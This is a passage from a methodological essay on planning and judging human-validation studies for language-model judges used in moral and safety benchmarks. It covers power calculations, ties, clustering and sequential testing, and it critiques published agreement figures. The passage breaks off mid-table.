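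If the builders selected the winning prompt on the same data used to calculate its tau, that tau is too high, and correcting the P values does not fix it. Suppose ten prompts all have a true tau of 0.5, and the builders test each on 50 responses. If the errors are independent, the winning prompt's measured tau will be about 0.60. If the errors correlate at 0.8, which is more realistic for similar prompts, it will be about 0.55. Measuring tau on held-out scenarios solves the problem, as it does for tie thresholds.

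To check whether their judge detected damaged audio, Sayyad and colleagues compared it with the human panel on six kinds of damage and eight qualities, which made 48 comparisons with seven or eight recordings each. Seven differences were significant without correction for multiple comparisons, and they warn that two or three of these could be false positives. Their first test also treated the judge's and the panel's results as if they came from different recordings. A paired test left only two significant differences, and in both the panel detected the damage in all eight recordings and the judge in none.

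Even if the people noticed the damage in all eight recordings and the judge noticed it in none, the P value would be 0.008. The Bonferroni threshold for 48 tests is 0.001, so no result from eight recordings could have passed. Eleven recordings would have been enough, but only with the same complete split.

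## A validation study planned from pilot to decision

A team can often make a metric pass by adjusting the threshold, the sample or the analysis after seeing the results, so it should settle all three beforehand. The hypothetical study below settles them in order. Its power figures are approximations that readers can check by hand, and the team should replace them with simulated figures before paying its raters.

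### The use and the threshold

Suppose a moral benchmark collects more answers than its reviewers can read. The team wants a language model judge to compare the answers to each scenario and pick out the weakest for reviewers to read first. This use requires response-level agreement within scenarios. A mistake by the judge wastes some of a reviewer's time, but people still make every final decision.

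The team decides that the judge must put more than 65% of pairs in the same order as people do. It leaves out pairs that people tied and gives half credit for pairs that only the judge tied. Without ties, 65% equals a tau of 0.3, which would be far too low for a leaderboard without human ratings. The team can set such a threshold by measuring a cheap alternative. If sorting the answers by length already gets 60% of pairs right, a judge that costs money should do clearly better.

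The raters' instructions must also match the metric's intended use, because a larger sample can't correct for asking raters the wrong question. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had people rate the same summaries in several ways. The word-overlap metric ROUGE-1 had a model-level tau of 0.84 with ratings that compared each summary with a reference summary, but −0.21 with ratings that compared it with the original article.

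### The pilot

The team draws 15 scenarios with four answers each and asks three people to rate every answer from 1 to 5. Each scenario gives six pairs of answers, so the pilot has 90 pairs. If the human ratings tie on 27 of them, the estimated tie rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 40%.

The pilot also gives an estimate of rater reliability and a rough estimate of clustering. If pairs were independent, the judge's accuracy would vary between scenarios with a variance of about $a(1-a)/m$, where *a* is its overall accuracy and *m* is the average number of untied pairs per scenario. For an accuracy of 75% and 4.2 pairs, the standard deviation would be 0.21. If the pilot shows 0.27 instead, the variance is about 1.6 times as large. This ratio estimates the design effect and implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.2. However, a variance estimated from 15 scenarios is imprecise,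 so the true design effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 4.

A pilot of this size can't precisely estimate the judge's accuracy. With 63 untied pairs and this much clustering, an observed accuracy of 75% has a 95% interval from about 61% to 89%. The team should instead plan for the lowest accuracy it would want the study to detect, which it sets at 75%.

### Scenarios, models and raters

The team can afford ratings for 240 answers. More answers per scenario give more pairs but also more clustering. The table assumes a 30% tie rate and an intraclass correlation of 0.2 throughout.

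| Answers per scenario | Scenarios | Pairs | Untied pairs | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 84 | 84 |
| 3 | 80 | 240 | 168 | 138 |
| 4 | 60 | 360 | 252 | 154 |
| 6 | 40 | 600 | 420 | 145 |
| 8 | 30 | 840 | 588 | 125 |

Four answers per scenario work best here, though three or six would be nearly as good. The correlation would probably fall somewhat with more answers, because a smaller share of the pairs would have an answer in common. The team draws the 60 scenarios at random from the benchmark, so that the result applies to the benchmark as a whole.

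The team can vary which four models answer each scenario. With ten models, it can arrange the scenarios so that each pair of models appears together in exactly eight of them and each model contributes 24 answers. This tests the judge on 45 pairs of models instead of six, with the same number of ratings.

Three people rate each answer, which makes 720 ratings, or 24 hours of work at two minutes per rating. The same three people rate all four answers to a scenario, in random order and without the models' names, so a strict rater lowers all four scores alike.

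### Power by hand

The 60 scenarios give 360 within-scenario pairs. The team removes the 30% that people rated as ties, which leaves 252 pairs, or 4.2 per scenario. The design effect is therefore 1 + 3.2 × 0.2 = 1.64, so the 252 pairs count as about 154 independent ones.

If the judge's true accuracy were exactly 65%, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.65\times0.35/154}$, or 3.85 percentage points. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore passes the judge if it gets at least 65 + 1.645 × 3.85 = 71.3% of pairs right. If its true accuracy is 75%, the standard error is 3.49 points, and 71.3% lies 1.05 standard errors below 75%. The judge then passes in about 85% of studies. In general,

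$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{a_1-a_0-1.645\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)/n_{\text{eff}}}}{\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

where $a_0$ is the threshold, $a_1$ the true accuracy, $n_{\text{eff}}$ the effective number of pairs, and Φ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets.

| Scenarios | Untied pairs | Effective number | Power, accuracy 75% | Power, accuracy 70% |
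|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 126 | 77 | 58% | 22% |
| 60 | 252 | 154 | 85% | 36% |
| 100 | 420 | 256 | 97% | 51% |
| 214 | 899 | 548 | over 99% | 80% |

The last column matters because rater noise lowers the judge's observed accuracy. Suppose the average of three raters puts 10% of the untied pairs in the wrong order, independently of the judge's errors. A judge that orders 75% of these pairs correctly by their true quality then matches the raters on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of them. With 60 scenarios, power falls from 85% to 36%. To reach 80% power, the team would need 214 scenarios, compared with 52 without the noise.

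If the 65% threshold refers to true quality, the team can lower it in the same way, to 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 62%. Power with 60 scenarios is then about 66%. The adjustment is legitimate only if the team makes it before the main study and has a good estimate of the noise.

The other assumptions matter less, unless they are badly wrong. With 60 scenarios and an accuracy of 75%, power is 92% if the intraclass correlation is 0.1 and 73% if it is 0.4. If people judge half the pairs to be ties instead of 30%, power is 79%. But if the design effect is 4, which the pilot can't rule out, power is about 50%.

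### What earlier studies could detect

Such calculations are rare. Liu and colleagues surveyed 55 papers on summarisation from 2022 and found that 39 included a human evaluation. Of these, 27 reported a significance test and none reported a power analysis. Kim (2026) notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers have very little guidance on how much human rating to keep when they validate benchmarks.

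Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined 117 comparisons between a new model and the best competing model, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer, and 57% of the experiments had three ratings per item. Card and colleagues simulated three raters who each rated 100 items, using typical amounts of variation from several large rating datasets. In the noisier of two settings, which was typical of most of the datasets, this design had adequate power only if the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even in the less noisy setting, detecting a difference of 0.05 required at least ten raters.

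Automatic scores have the same problem. Card and colleagues estimated that a typical translation test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point. They also warn that significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the size of effects. In the worked example, a judge with an observable accuracy of 70% passes a 60-scenario study only if its measured accuracy is at least 71.3%. The average measured accuracy in passing studies would therefore be 74%. With 30 scenarios, it would be 77%.

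Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of larger samples using about 22,000 human-scored summaries. When two summarisation systems differed by one to two points on ROUGE-1, power was around 20% with 100 articles and 50% with 500. They also compared 20 metrics in 190 pairs by their model-level tau. Larger samples produced more significant differences, but metrics of similar quality remained hard to separate. The confidence intervals for a single metric's tau were wide, though they narrowed as the number of articles grew. However, the main dataset had only 12 systems, and adding articles can't make up for having so few.

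*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) is an exception because the researchers planned the size of their validation sample. They studied medical sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false medical claim. A language model judged all 1.2 million trials, and the first author and a physician labelled a sample to check its judgments. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They sized the sample to test whether kappa was above 0.60, assuming a true value of 0.80.

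| Step | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Independent trials, one rater | 173 |
| 48 trials per medical question, design effect 3.35 | 580 |
| Two raters per trial, which multiplies the variance by 0.75 | 435 |

The study used 480 trials. The starting figure of 173 corresponds to 95% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the plan was generous if its assumptions held. The weakest assumption was an intraclass correlation of 0.05, because all 480 trials came from only ten questions. With 48 trials per question, a correlation of 0.2 would raise the design effect to 10.4 and the required sample to about 1,350 trials, and 480 trials would give only about 62% power. With four trials per question and many more questions, about 208 trials would have been enough even at a correlation of 0.2.

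The observed kappa was 0.866, well above 0.60. But it measures agreement with the two raters' reconciled labels, while the power analysis was for the average of the judge's agreement with each rater. The sample was also balanced, so the judge's verdict was "sycophantic" for about half of it, compared with about 5% of the full data. In a balanced sample, a kappa of 0.866 means that the judge and the raters agree on about 93% of trials. If the other 7% were spread evenly over both verdicts, the judge would miss more sycophantic answers in the full data than it correctly flagged, because "not sycophantic" verdicts are about 20 times as common there. This is only a possibility, because Ping and colleagues do not say how the disagreements were divided.

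### The simulation that replaces the formula

The hand calculation treats rater errors as independent of the judge's errors and represents all clustering with one number. In practice, raters and judges both make most of their mistakes on answers of similar quality. A simulation can include this, because it generates complete datasets and runs the planned analysis on each:

1. Set the numbers of scenarios, models, answers per scenario and raters, and assign models to scenarios as in the real study.
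2. Draw the true quality of model *i*'s answer to scenario *j* as $q_{ij}=\mu_i+s_j+u_{ij}$. The three terms are the model's general quality, the scenario's easiness, and how well this model happens to handle this scenario.
3. Draw each rater's score as $h_{ijk}=q_{ij}+b_k+c_{ik}+e_{ijk}$, where $b_k$ is rater *k*'s leniency, $c_{ik}$ the rater's leaning towards model *i*, and $e_{ijk}$ random error. Round each score to the rating scale, then average over the raters.
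4. Draw the metric's score as $m_{ij}=\lambda_j q_{ij}+d_i+g_{ij}$, where $\lambda_j$ describes how well the metric reads scenario *j*, $d_i$ is its leaning towards model *i*, and $g_{ij}$ is random error. Round it to the metric's scale.
5. Compute the planned statistic, with the planned treatment of ties, and run the planned test.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 2,000 times. The share of datasets in which the metric passes is the estimated power.

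The scenario effect is a multiplier, $\lambda_j$, because adding the same amount to all four answers to a scenario would not change their order. If $\lambda_j$ varies, the metric ranks answers well in some scenarios, at random in others, and in reverse where it misinterprets the dilemma. Its errors then cluster by scenario, as they do in real data.

The team adjusts the variances until the simulated data match the pilot's tie rate, rater reliability and spread of accuracy between scenarios. For the random error in ratings, the team can take starting values from the datasets of Card and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of this error was 0.16 in their lower-noise setting and 0.26 in their higher-noise one, or about 0.6 and 1 point on a scale from 1 to 5.

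The team then runs the simulation with a judge whose long-run accuracy is exactly 65%. If clearly more than 5% of the datasets pass, the planned test is too lenient, and the team needs to fix it before interpreting its power. The team then repeats the simulation with a judge whose accuracy is 75%, and then under a range of less favourable assumptions about noise and clustering.

With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about two percentage points. Testing the code on a simple case with a known answer is also worthwhile. For the difference between two models with accuracies of 85% and 87%, each tested on 4,724 items, Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* got a power of 80.0% from a formula and 80.2% from a simulation.

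A team with a large existing dataset can skip the model of true quality. Liu and colleagues drew samples of the desired size from their real ratings, with replacement, ran the significance test on each, and counted the significant results. This method keeps the real distribution of ties and errors but treats the observed difference as the true one, so a pilot of 15 scenarios is too small for it.

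### Fixing the analysis and keeping tuning data apart

Before the main ratings begin, the team writes down the statistic, the threshold, the significance level and the rules for excluding careless raters. It also decides to count a pair as an error if the judge refuses to score an answer in it, because leaving those answers out would reward a judge for refusing the hard ones.

The team computes the interval by resampling whole scenarios, so it supports a claim about these ten models on other scenarios. Ten models are too few to support a precise claim about future models. As a secondary check, the team leaves out each model in turn and recomputes the accuracy to see whether the result depends on any single model.

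The team must finalize the judge's prompt before comparing the judge's scores with the main ratings. Arawjo advises tuning a judge only on data excluded from the later analysis, and counts even informal changes as cheating, such as looking over a few disagreements and rewording the prompt. The team can tune the judge on the 15 pilot scenarios and leave the 60 main scenarios untouched. Multiple versions of the same dilemma belong in the same set, because otherwise the team may tune the judge on one scenario and test it on a nearly identical one.

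### Pass, fail or undecided

A judge that doesn't pass has not necessarily failed. It fails only if the data show that its accuracy is below 65%, which takes a second test in the opposite direction. With 252 untied pairs and the planned amount of clustering, the judge passes if it gets at least 180 right and fails if it gets at most 147 right. From 148 to 179, the study is undecided. These are the approximate chances of each outcome:

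| True accuracy against the raters | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 15% | under 1% |
| 70% | 36% | 64% | under 1% |
| 65% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 60% | under 1% | 63% | 37% |
| 55% | under 1% | 18% | 82% |

Suppose the judge gets 174 pairs right, or 69%. The 90% interval, which corresponds to the two one-sided tests, runs from about 63% to 75%. The team should report that the judge may be good enough or slightly too weak. Until there is more evidence, reviewers keep choosing answers without the judge.

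Real studies end this way too, as Tang and Qu's preregistered comparison with a three-person panel did. They had also decided in advance that if the best model matched a five-person panel, they would abandon their claim that language models can't replace people. The best model did not match that panel on the English data, so they could neither confirm the claim nor abandon it.

The plan can also include a next step for an undecided result. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation cheaper, a staged evaluation may accept, reject, escalate to more expensive testing or abstain.

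### Adding scenarios without inflating the error

If a team responds to an undecided result by rating more scenarios and testing again without a plan, it raises the chance of passing a judge that should not pass. A judge with a true accuracy of exactly 65% passes a single test 5% of the time. If the team tests after 60 scenarios and, if necessary, again after 120, that judge passes about 8% of the time. With five equally spaced tests, it passes about 13% of the time. If the team could keep adding scenarios and retesting forever, the judge would be certain to pass eventually.

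Klim McPherson explained this problem to doctors in 1974 and showed that stricter significance thresholds solve it, as the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts. A sequential plan fixes the number of tests beforehand and makes each one strict enough to keep the total error at the chosen level. Pocock's method uses the same threshold for every test. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives an example with three tests, where a result is significant only if its P value is below 0.011, which keeps the total one-sided error at 2.5%. The maximum sample is 15% larger than a single test with the same power would need, but the study can stop much earlier.

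For tests after 60 and 120 scenarios and a total error of 5%, Pocock's method requires a P value below about 0.030 each time. These are again approximations:

| True accuracy | Passes after 60 | Passes after 60 or 120 | Passes a single test after 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| 70% | 28% | 53% | 58% |
| 65% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

If the judge's accuracy is 75%, the sequential plan needs about 73 scenarios on average and has only slightly less power than rating all 120. It can also stop early when the judge is clearly below the threshold or when a pass has become very unlikely.

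In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to comparisons between AI models, and they suggest using it for human annotation too. They compared 1,000 pairs of leading models on a benchmark of images and text. A fixed sample of 1,200 items separated 55% of the pairs with 95% confidence, while their sequential method, which could continue up to the full benchmark, separated 76%. When the models differed by more than two points, the sequential method usually saved at least 60% of the items.

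Arviv and colleagues note that Pocock's method assumes independent observations, a roughly normal test statistic and a fixed number of tests. In the worked example, the independent units are scenarios, so each batch must contain complete scenarios. The scenarios must also be in random order, because a file that lists the easy dilemmas first would make the judge look good at the first test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian stopping rule, points out that the evaluation software Inspect can shuffle items but does not by default.

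Raters can also undermine a good plan if they learn that the judge is close to passing, because they may start to rate differently. *Don’t Forget the Psychology in Analyses of Psychological Data* recommends keeping research staff unaware of interim results, for example by having an independent analyst or a program run the tests.

Newer methods let a team check its results after every observation. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from an ordinary test with a planned sample size. At each step they calculate how likely that test is to end in rejection if the null hypothesis holds for all the data still to come, and stop once this probability is high enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals for studies in which a language model scores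 every item and people check a random selection. The team can check the interval at any time and stop paying for ratings once it is narrow enough.

If the team had no sequential plan and its result is undecided, it can run a new study with new scenarios and test only the new data. This wastes the old ratings but keeps the new test's error rate at 5%. The team should then report both studies, because a judge with an accuracy of exactly 65% has an almost 10% chance of passing at least one of two such studies.

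### What to report

Readers should be able to repeat the calculation and judge whether the result covers their own use of the metric. For that they need:

- the intended use, the acceptance threshold, the reason for choosing it and the date on which the team fixed it
- the numbers of scenarios, models and responses, and how the team selected them
- who the raters were, what instructions they had, how many rated each response, how well they agreed and how the team combined their scores
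- the metric's exact version, prompt and settings, and the data used to tune it
- the share of pairs tied by people, by the metric and by both, and how the statistic counts them
- the planned power, with the assumed accuracy, tie rate, rater noise and clustering, and the simulation code
- the number of planned tests, the number carried out and the significance level of each
- the measured agreement and its interval, what the team resampled to get the interval, and the verdict of pass, fail or undecided
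- the result of a cheap baseline, such as response length, on the same pairs
- every departure from the plan, including excluded raters and missing scores
- the individual ratings, without names, next to the metric's scores

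## What validation of moral and safety metrics has shown

Most validation studies of moral and safety benchmarks check whether a metric gives single responses the same labels or scores as people do. They rarely test whether it ranks models correctly, so they report kappas, F1 scores, percentages and Pearson correlations instead of Kendall's taus. A few hundred responses were usually enough to show that a metric beats chance, but often too few to tell two judges apart. The most serious doubts are about problems a larger sample would not fix, such as badly chosen criteria.

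### Marking criteria in moral arguments

*MoReBench* chose its judge using 100 randomly drawn scenarios, each answered by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Two experts independently marked whether each of the 300 responses met each criterion, and their kappa was 0.75. *MoReBench* then picked one expert's labels at random as the standard, which gave it 7,176 labels.

The builders scored each candidate judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 for "met" and its F1 for "not met". They computed this once for each of the three models and once for each of the two kinds of scenario, then kept the lowest of the five scores. This guards against choosing a judge that does well overall but misjudges one model's responses. GPT-5 scored 77.5% and the open model GPT-oss-120B scored 76.3%. They chose GPT-oss-120B because it cost $1.91 to run, compared with $156 for GPT-5.

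If two labellers say "met" equally often, their macro-F1 and kappa are related by

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac{1+\kappa}{2}$$

The experts' kappa of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a macro-F1 of 87.5%, and the judge's macro-F1 of 76.3% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.53. The judge agreed with an expert less than a second expert did. Part of the gap is because the judge's figure comes from its worst group, while the experts' figure covers all groups.

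Each model contributed 2,392 labels. If the labels were independent, the 95% interval for the judge's score would be roughly ±1.7 points. But about 24 labels come from each response, and an intraclass correlation of 0.1 would widen the interval to about ±3 points. The scores of the 12 judges in the paper's main comparison span only 3.8 points. Because all the judges marked the same responses, the differences between them are more precise than their separate scores, but judges with close scores, such as GPT-oss-120B and GPT-4.1 (75.9%), may well be equally good.

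With three models, the study could not have tested model-level agreement, because a metric that ranks them at random matches the human order one time in six.

### Rating morals and arguments

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested BERTScore, an older kind of metric, on 709 fables. Three language models each wrote a moral for every fable, and people rated from 1 to 5 how well each moral fitted the story. The paper compared these ratings with the BERTScore similarity between each moral and the traditional one.

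| Model that wrote the morals | Average human rating | Average BERTScore | Pearson correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.83 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.76 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.66 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.39 |

The intervals, calculated with Fisher's formula, show that the relation is almost certainly real but weak. If the scores are normally distributed, correlations of this size mean that BERTScore orders about 40% of pairs wrongly. Noise in the ratings explains only part of the weak correlation. If the average ratings had a reliability of 0.6, the corrected correlations would be only 0.36 to 0.45.

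Each correlation compares one model's morals across different fables, so none shows whether better models get higher BERTScores. BERTScore and the human ratings rank the three models in the same order, but three models are too few to establish that the two measures agree, and the gap of 0.07 between the top two human ratings is about the size of its standard error.

Marcuzzo and colleagues also looked at where the two measures diverged. In one fable, a victorious rooster crows from a rooftop until an eagle carries him off. All three models wrote a moral close to the traditional "Pride goes before destruction", but raters often preferred the more elaborate wording. The researchers suspect that raters compared the three morals, although they had been told to rate each one separately. Some of BERTScore's apparent errors may therefore come from the rating procedure.

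Agreement was lower still in a study of personalised advice. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate from 1 to 5 how well a response's reasons supported its recommendation. To check this judge, 52 people using the same rubric gave 549 ratings of 299 responses. The weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.21 between the judge and a person and 0.10 between two people.

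Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that the judge agreed with people about twice as strongly as people agreed with each other. Both levels of agreement are so low that the comparison is unreliable. The ratings include about 250 pairs of human scores for the same response, so the interval for the human kappa runs from about −0.02 to 0.22, which includes the judge's 0.21.

The judge may still be fairly good. If the human kappa is treated as the reliability of one rater, the correction for attenuation puts the judge's correlation with the true scores at 0.21/√0.10, or about 0.67. With a reliability of 0.05 it would be about 0.95, and with 0.20 about 0.47, so the study cannot distinguish an excellent judge from a mediocre one. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take about 21 raters per response, but this study averaged fewer than two. Reliability may be low partly because most responses were good.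 The average human rating was 4.01, which leaves little variation for raters to agree on.

The averages for each method show a clearer problem:

| Method of producing the advice | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Prompt naming the user's relevant values | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The same prompt and additional training | 3.88 | 3.41 |

The judge ranked the three methods as people did, but its score fell by 0.56 from the first method to the last, while people's scores fell by 0.22. Collecting more ratings would measure this exaggeration more precisely but would not reduce it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the judge marks responses down partly for expressing values such as power and achievement, even though its instructions forbid doing so.

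In a second metric, GPT-4o-mini rates how strongly a response expresses particular values. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with 3,060 ratings from 51 people. Treating the human ratings as independent gives an interval from 0.45 to 0.51, but each person gave 60 ratings, and an intraclass correlation of 0.05 within raters would widen the interval to between 0.42 and 0.53. The pooled ratings also mixed values that mattered in a scenario with values that did not. People gave the irrelevant values clearly lower scores, so part of the correlation may come from the metric recognising what a scenario is about rather than detecting how responses differ.

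### How hard it is to get a human ranking

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of moral analyses and used no automatic metric. They turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and uses the strengths of two systems to predict how often one beats the other. Their work shows how much effort it takes to produce a human ranking that a metric could be tested against.

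Kilov and colleagues' first experiment compared six language models and a set of answers from ordinary people on 12 published scenarios. Unusually, they did a power analysis beforehand. They calculated that they needed eight comparisons of every pair of systems on every scenario, which would give 86% power if the best system beat the worst 60% of the time. They recruited 590 raters for this experiment and 586 more for a second, which added answers from philosophers. They also published 95% intervals for each system's strength.

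On the average comparison, 72% of raters in the first experiment and 73% in the second chose the more popular answer. These figures overstate agreement, because one answer is usually more popular by chance. The numbers of raters imply about 12 choices per comparison in the first experiment and nine in the second. If raters had chosen at random, the average share choosing the more popular answer would have been 61% in the first and 64% in the second. The observed rates suggest that two randomly picked raters would agree only about 60% of the time.

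The ranked lists are short, even with more than a thousand raters. The first experiment ranked seven systems, so a metric could misorder at most four of the 21 pairs and still be significantly better than chance. Each system also gave only one answer per scenario. A standard Bradley–Terry analysis treats those answers as fixed, so its intervals show how much the results might vary if other raters judged the same 12 answers, but not how much they might vary with 12 new scenarios.

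### Safety labels

Safety judges have agreed with people more closely, probably because their task is simpler. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu et al., 2026) tests models that accept text, images, video and sound. Five language models vote on whether the tested model understood its input, whether its response is harmful and whether it refuses. To check the votes, three trained people labelled 500 responses, drawn in proportion from the models and types of input.

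The kappa between the human majority and the judges' majority was 0.86 for understanding, 0.83 for refusal and 0.78 for harm, averaging 0.82, compared with 0.84 between people. On harm, the two majorities agreed on 89.6% of responses. The 95% interval is about 87% to 92% for this percentage and 0.72 to 0.84 for the harm kappa.

Pan and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements about harm to ambiguity. Of the 39 they classify, 24 concerned borderline severity, ten depended on cultural context and five were real errors by the judges. But an accuracy of 89.6% on 500 responses implies 52 disagreements, which leaves 13 unexplained. If all 13 were judge errors, the share of real errors would rise from 13% to 35%. In the benchmark itself, people review every three-to-two vote, about 12% of the votes on harm, so the final labels should be more accurate than the votes in this test.

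*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked GPT-4o's labels against those of 35 people, who each labelled 100 samples. For categories, the study counted exact matches. For severity, it asked people which of two texts was worse and counted how often GPT-4o's scores gave the same order.

| Label | Measure | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a harmful request | Exact match | 84.6% | 80% to 88% |
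| Risk of the request | Pairs in the same order | 97.7% | 96% to 99% |
| Purpose of each step in the model's reasoning | Exact match | 89.4% | 86% to 92% |
| Risk of the answer | Pairs in the same order | 98.9% | 97% to 99.6% |
| How practicable the answer is | Pairs in the same order | 96.6% | 94% to 98% |

The intervals assume 350 independent items per row, because all five percentages match whole-number counts out of 350. Without ties, ordering 98.9% of pairs correctly would give a Kendall's tau of 0.98, far higher than any other result in this field. That result depends heavily on how many of the pairs were easy to order, such as a refusal next to a detailed plan.

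Comparing pairs also doesn't check the scores themselves. The benchmark averages risk scores from 0 to 3, and a judge that scored every answer one level too low would still order every pair correctly. Gao and colleagues had good reason to choose pairs, since they wanted to avoid the subjective bias of absolute ratings, but checking the scores would require some absolute human ratings as well.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had one person label 185 responses, deliberately including extra unsafe ones. The kappa between this person and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 0.86 for whether a response gave unsafe help and 0.91 for whether it refused. If about half the labels were "unsafe", the 95% confidence interval for the first kappa is 0.79 to 0.93. Because only one person labeled the responses, we can't tell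 whether other people would have agreed with the labels.

The researchers also compared Claude with a second judge, GPT-4o, on 250 responses. The two judges agreed on 95.2%, but the kappa was only 0.67. One judge flagged 21 responses as unsafe and the other flagged 19, and the figures imply that both flagged only 14 of the 26 that at least one of them flagged. Zhou and colleagues note that the two totals are nearly identical. This supports the overall rate of unsafe responses, because the disagreements roughly cancel, but gives little support to the label of any particular response.

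### The results side by side

None of these papers gives an interval beside its main agreement figure, so the intervals below are approximate and calculated from the published numbers. "Harm" refers to the harm label only, and the *MoReBench* interval assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within responses.

| Study | What people judged | Sample | Raters | Agreement with the metric | 95% interval |
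|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MoReBench* | Whether a response meets a criterion | 300 responses | 2 | Macro-F1 0.76 | 0.73 to 0.79 |
| Marcuzzo and colleagues | Fit of a moral to a fable | 709 fables, 3 morals each | 5 in all | Correlation 0.28 to 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.41 across models |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Logical quality | 299 responses | 52 in all | Weighted kappa 0.21 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Values expressed | 510 response evaluations | 51 in all | Correlation 0.48 | 0.42 to 0.53 |
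| Kilov and colleagues | Better of two analyses | 12 scenarios per experiment | 590 and 586 | No metric tested | Published for system strengths |
| Pan and colleagues | Harm | 500 responses | 3 | Kappa 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| Gao and colleagues | Riskier of two answers | Probably 350 pairs | 35 in all | 98.9% of pairs | 97% to 99.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Unsafe help | 185 responses | 1 | Kappa 0.86 | 0.79 to 0.93 |

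Judges did well at recognising harm and refusals, but worse at marking or rating the quality of moral arguments. The statistics differ too much for a finer comparison. The samples also differ, and including extra unsafe responses or clearly different pairs raises agreement.

### When the conditions change

A validation result applies to responses like those in the sample. Error rates can change with the model, the language, the type of text and the share of harmful responses, even if the judge and its prompt stay the same.

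A single accuracy figure for a whole validation sample can hide different amounts of error in different models' scores. In the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, the accuracy, precision and F1 of the harm labels imply that the five judges wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless responses in the validation sample. Yet the benchmark reports that Gemini 3 Flash, one of the tested models, responded harmfully to only 3.9% of the single-medium inputs that it understood. That score is too low for the judges to have wrongly flagged 10% of the model's harmless responses. Their false alarm rate for those responses must have been lower, perhaps because clear refusals are easy to label or because people corrected the close votes. Some other group of responses must then have had a higher rate than average.

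Zhou and colleagues checked their judge in separate language conditions. For unsafe help, its kappa was 0.92 on 75 English responses, 0.82 on 55 Chinese ones and 0.81 on 55 that mixed the two languages. These samples are too small to establish their claim that the judge's reliability is stable. Again assuming balanced labels, the interval for the mixed-language kappa runs from about 0.65 to 0.97. The drop of 0.11 from English could be chance, or the true drop could be more than twice as large. The kappa for refusals also fell, from 0.95 in English to 0.85 in mixed-language responses.

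Repeating a test under the same conditions does not reveal such problems. Zhou and colleagues ran 370 prompts five times each on two models. No response went from safe to unsafe between runs, although the wording usually changed in the one model where they compared it. This shows the procedure is repeatable, but a judge that misclassifies a kind of response may do so every time.

*MoReBench* validated its judge on responses from three models, but its main results score the thinking traces of 14. A thinking trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It may be longer or less orderly than a response, and some companies release only a summary. The 14 models also include the judge itself, GPT-oss-120B, which was not among the three used in the validation. There is no obvious sign that it favoured itself, since it met fewer criteria than the average model on all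 five dimensions of the rubric. Experts could test the judge's accuracy more directly by marking a few dozen thinking traces from the models left out of the validation.

New scenarios can change even how human raters rank a model against people. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, raters ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet above ordinary people at identifying what mattered morally, with an estimated win rate of 53%. In the second, which used unpublished scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, the estimate fell to 41%. They conclude that published scenarios make the task too easy by pointing out what matters. However, the human answers also came from different people in each experiment, and most raters lived in North America in the first and Britain in the second. Whatever caused the change, a metric that had matched the first ranking would need a new check before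 use on the second kind of scenario.

### Whether the rubric measures moral reasoning

The validation of the *MoReBench* judge took the rubric's criteria as given, so it could not test whether they belonged there. Experts can agree perfectly on whether a response meets a criterion even if that criterion should not be in the rubric. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* argues that much of the models' poor performance on the benchmark is due to flaws in the criteria and in how its questions are asked.

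The paper first tested models on the philosophers' task of writing a rubric. For 100 scenarios, the same GPT-oss-120B judge then checked how many of the human criteria, weighted by importance, also appeared in the model's rubric.

| Model | Human criteria covered by its rubric | Score of its open-ended response |
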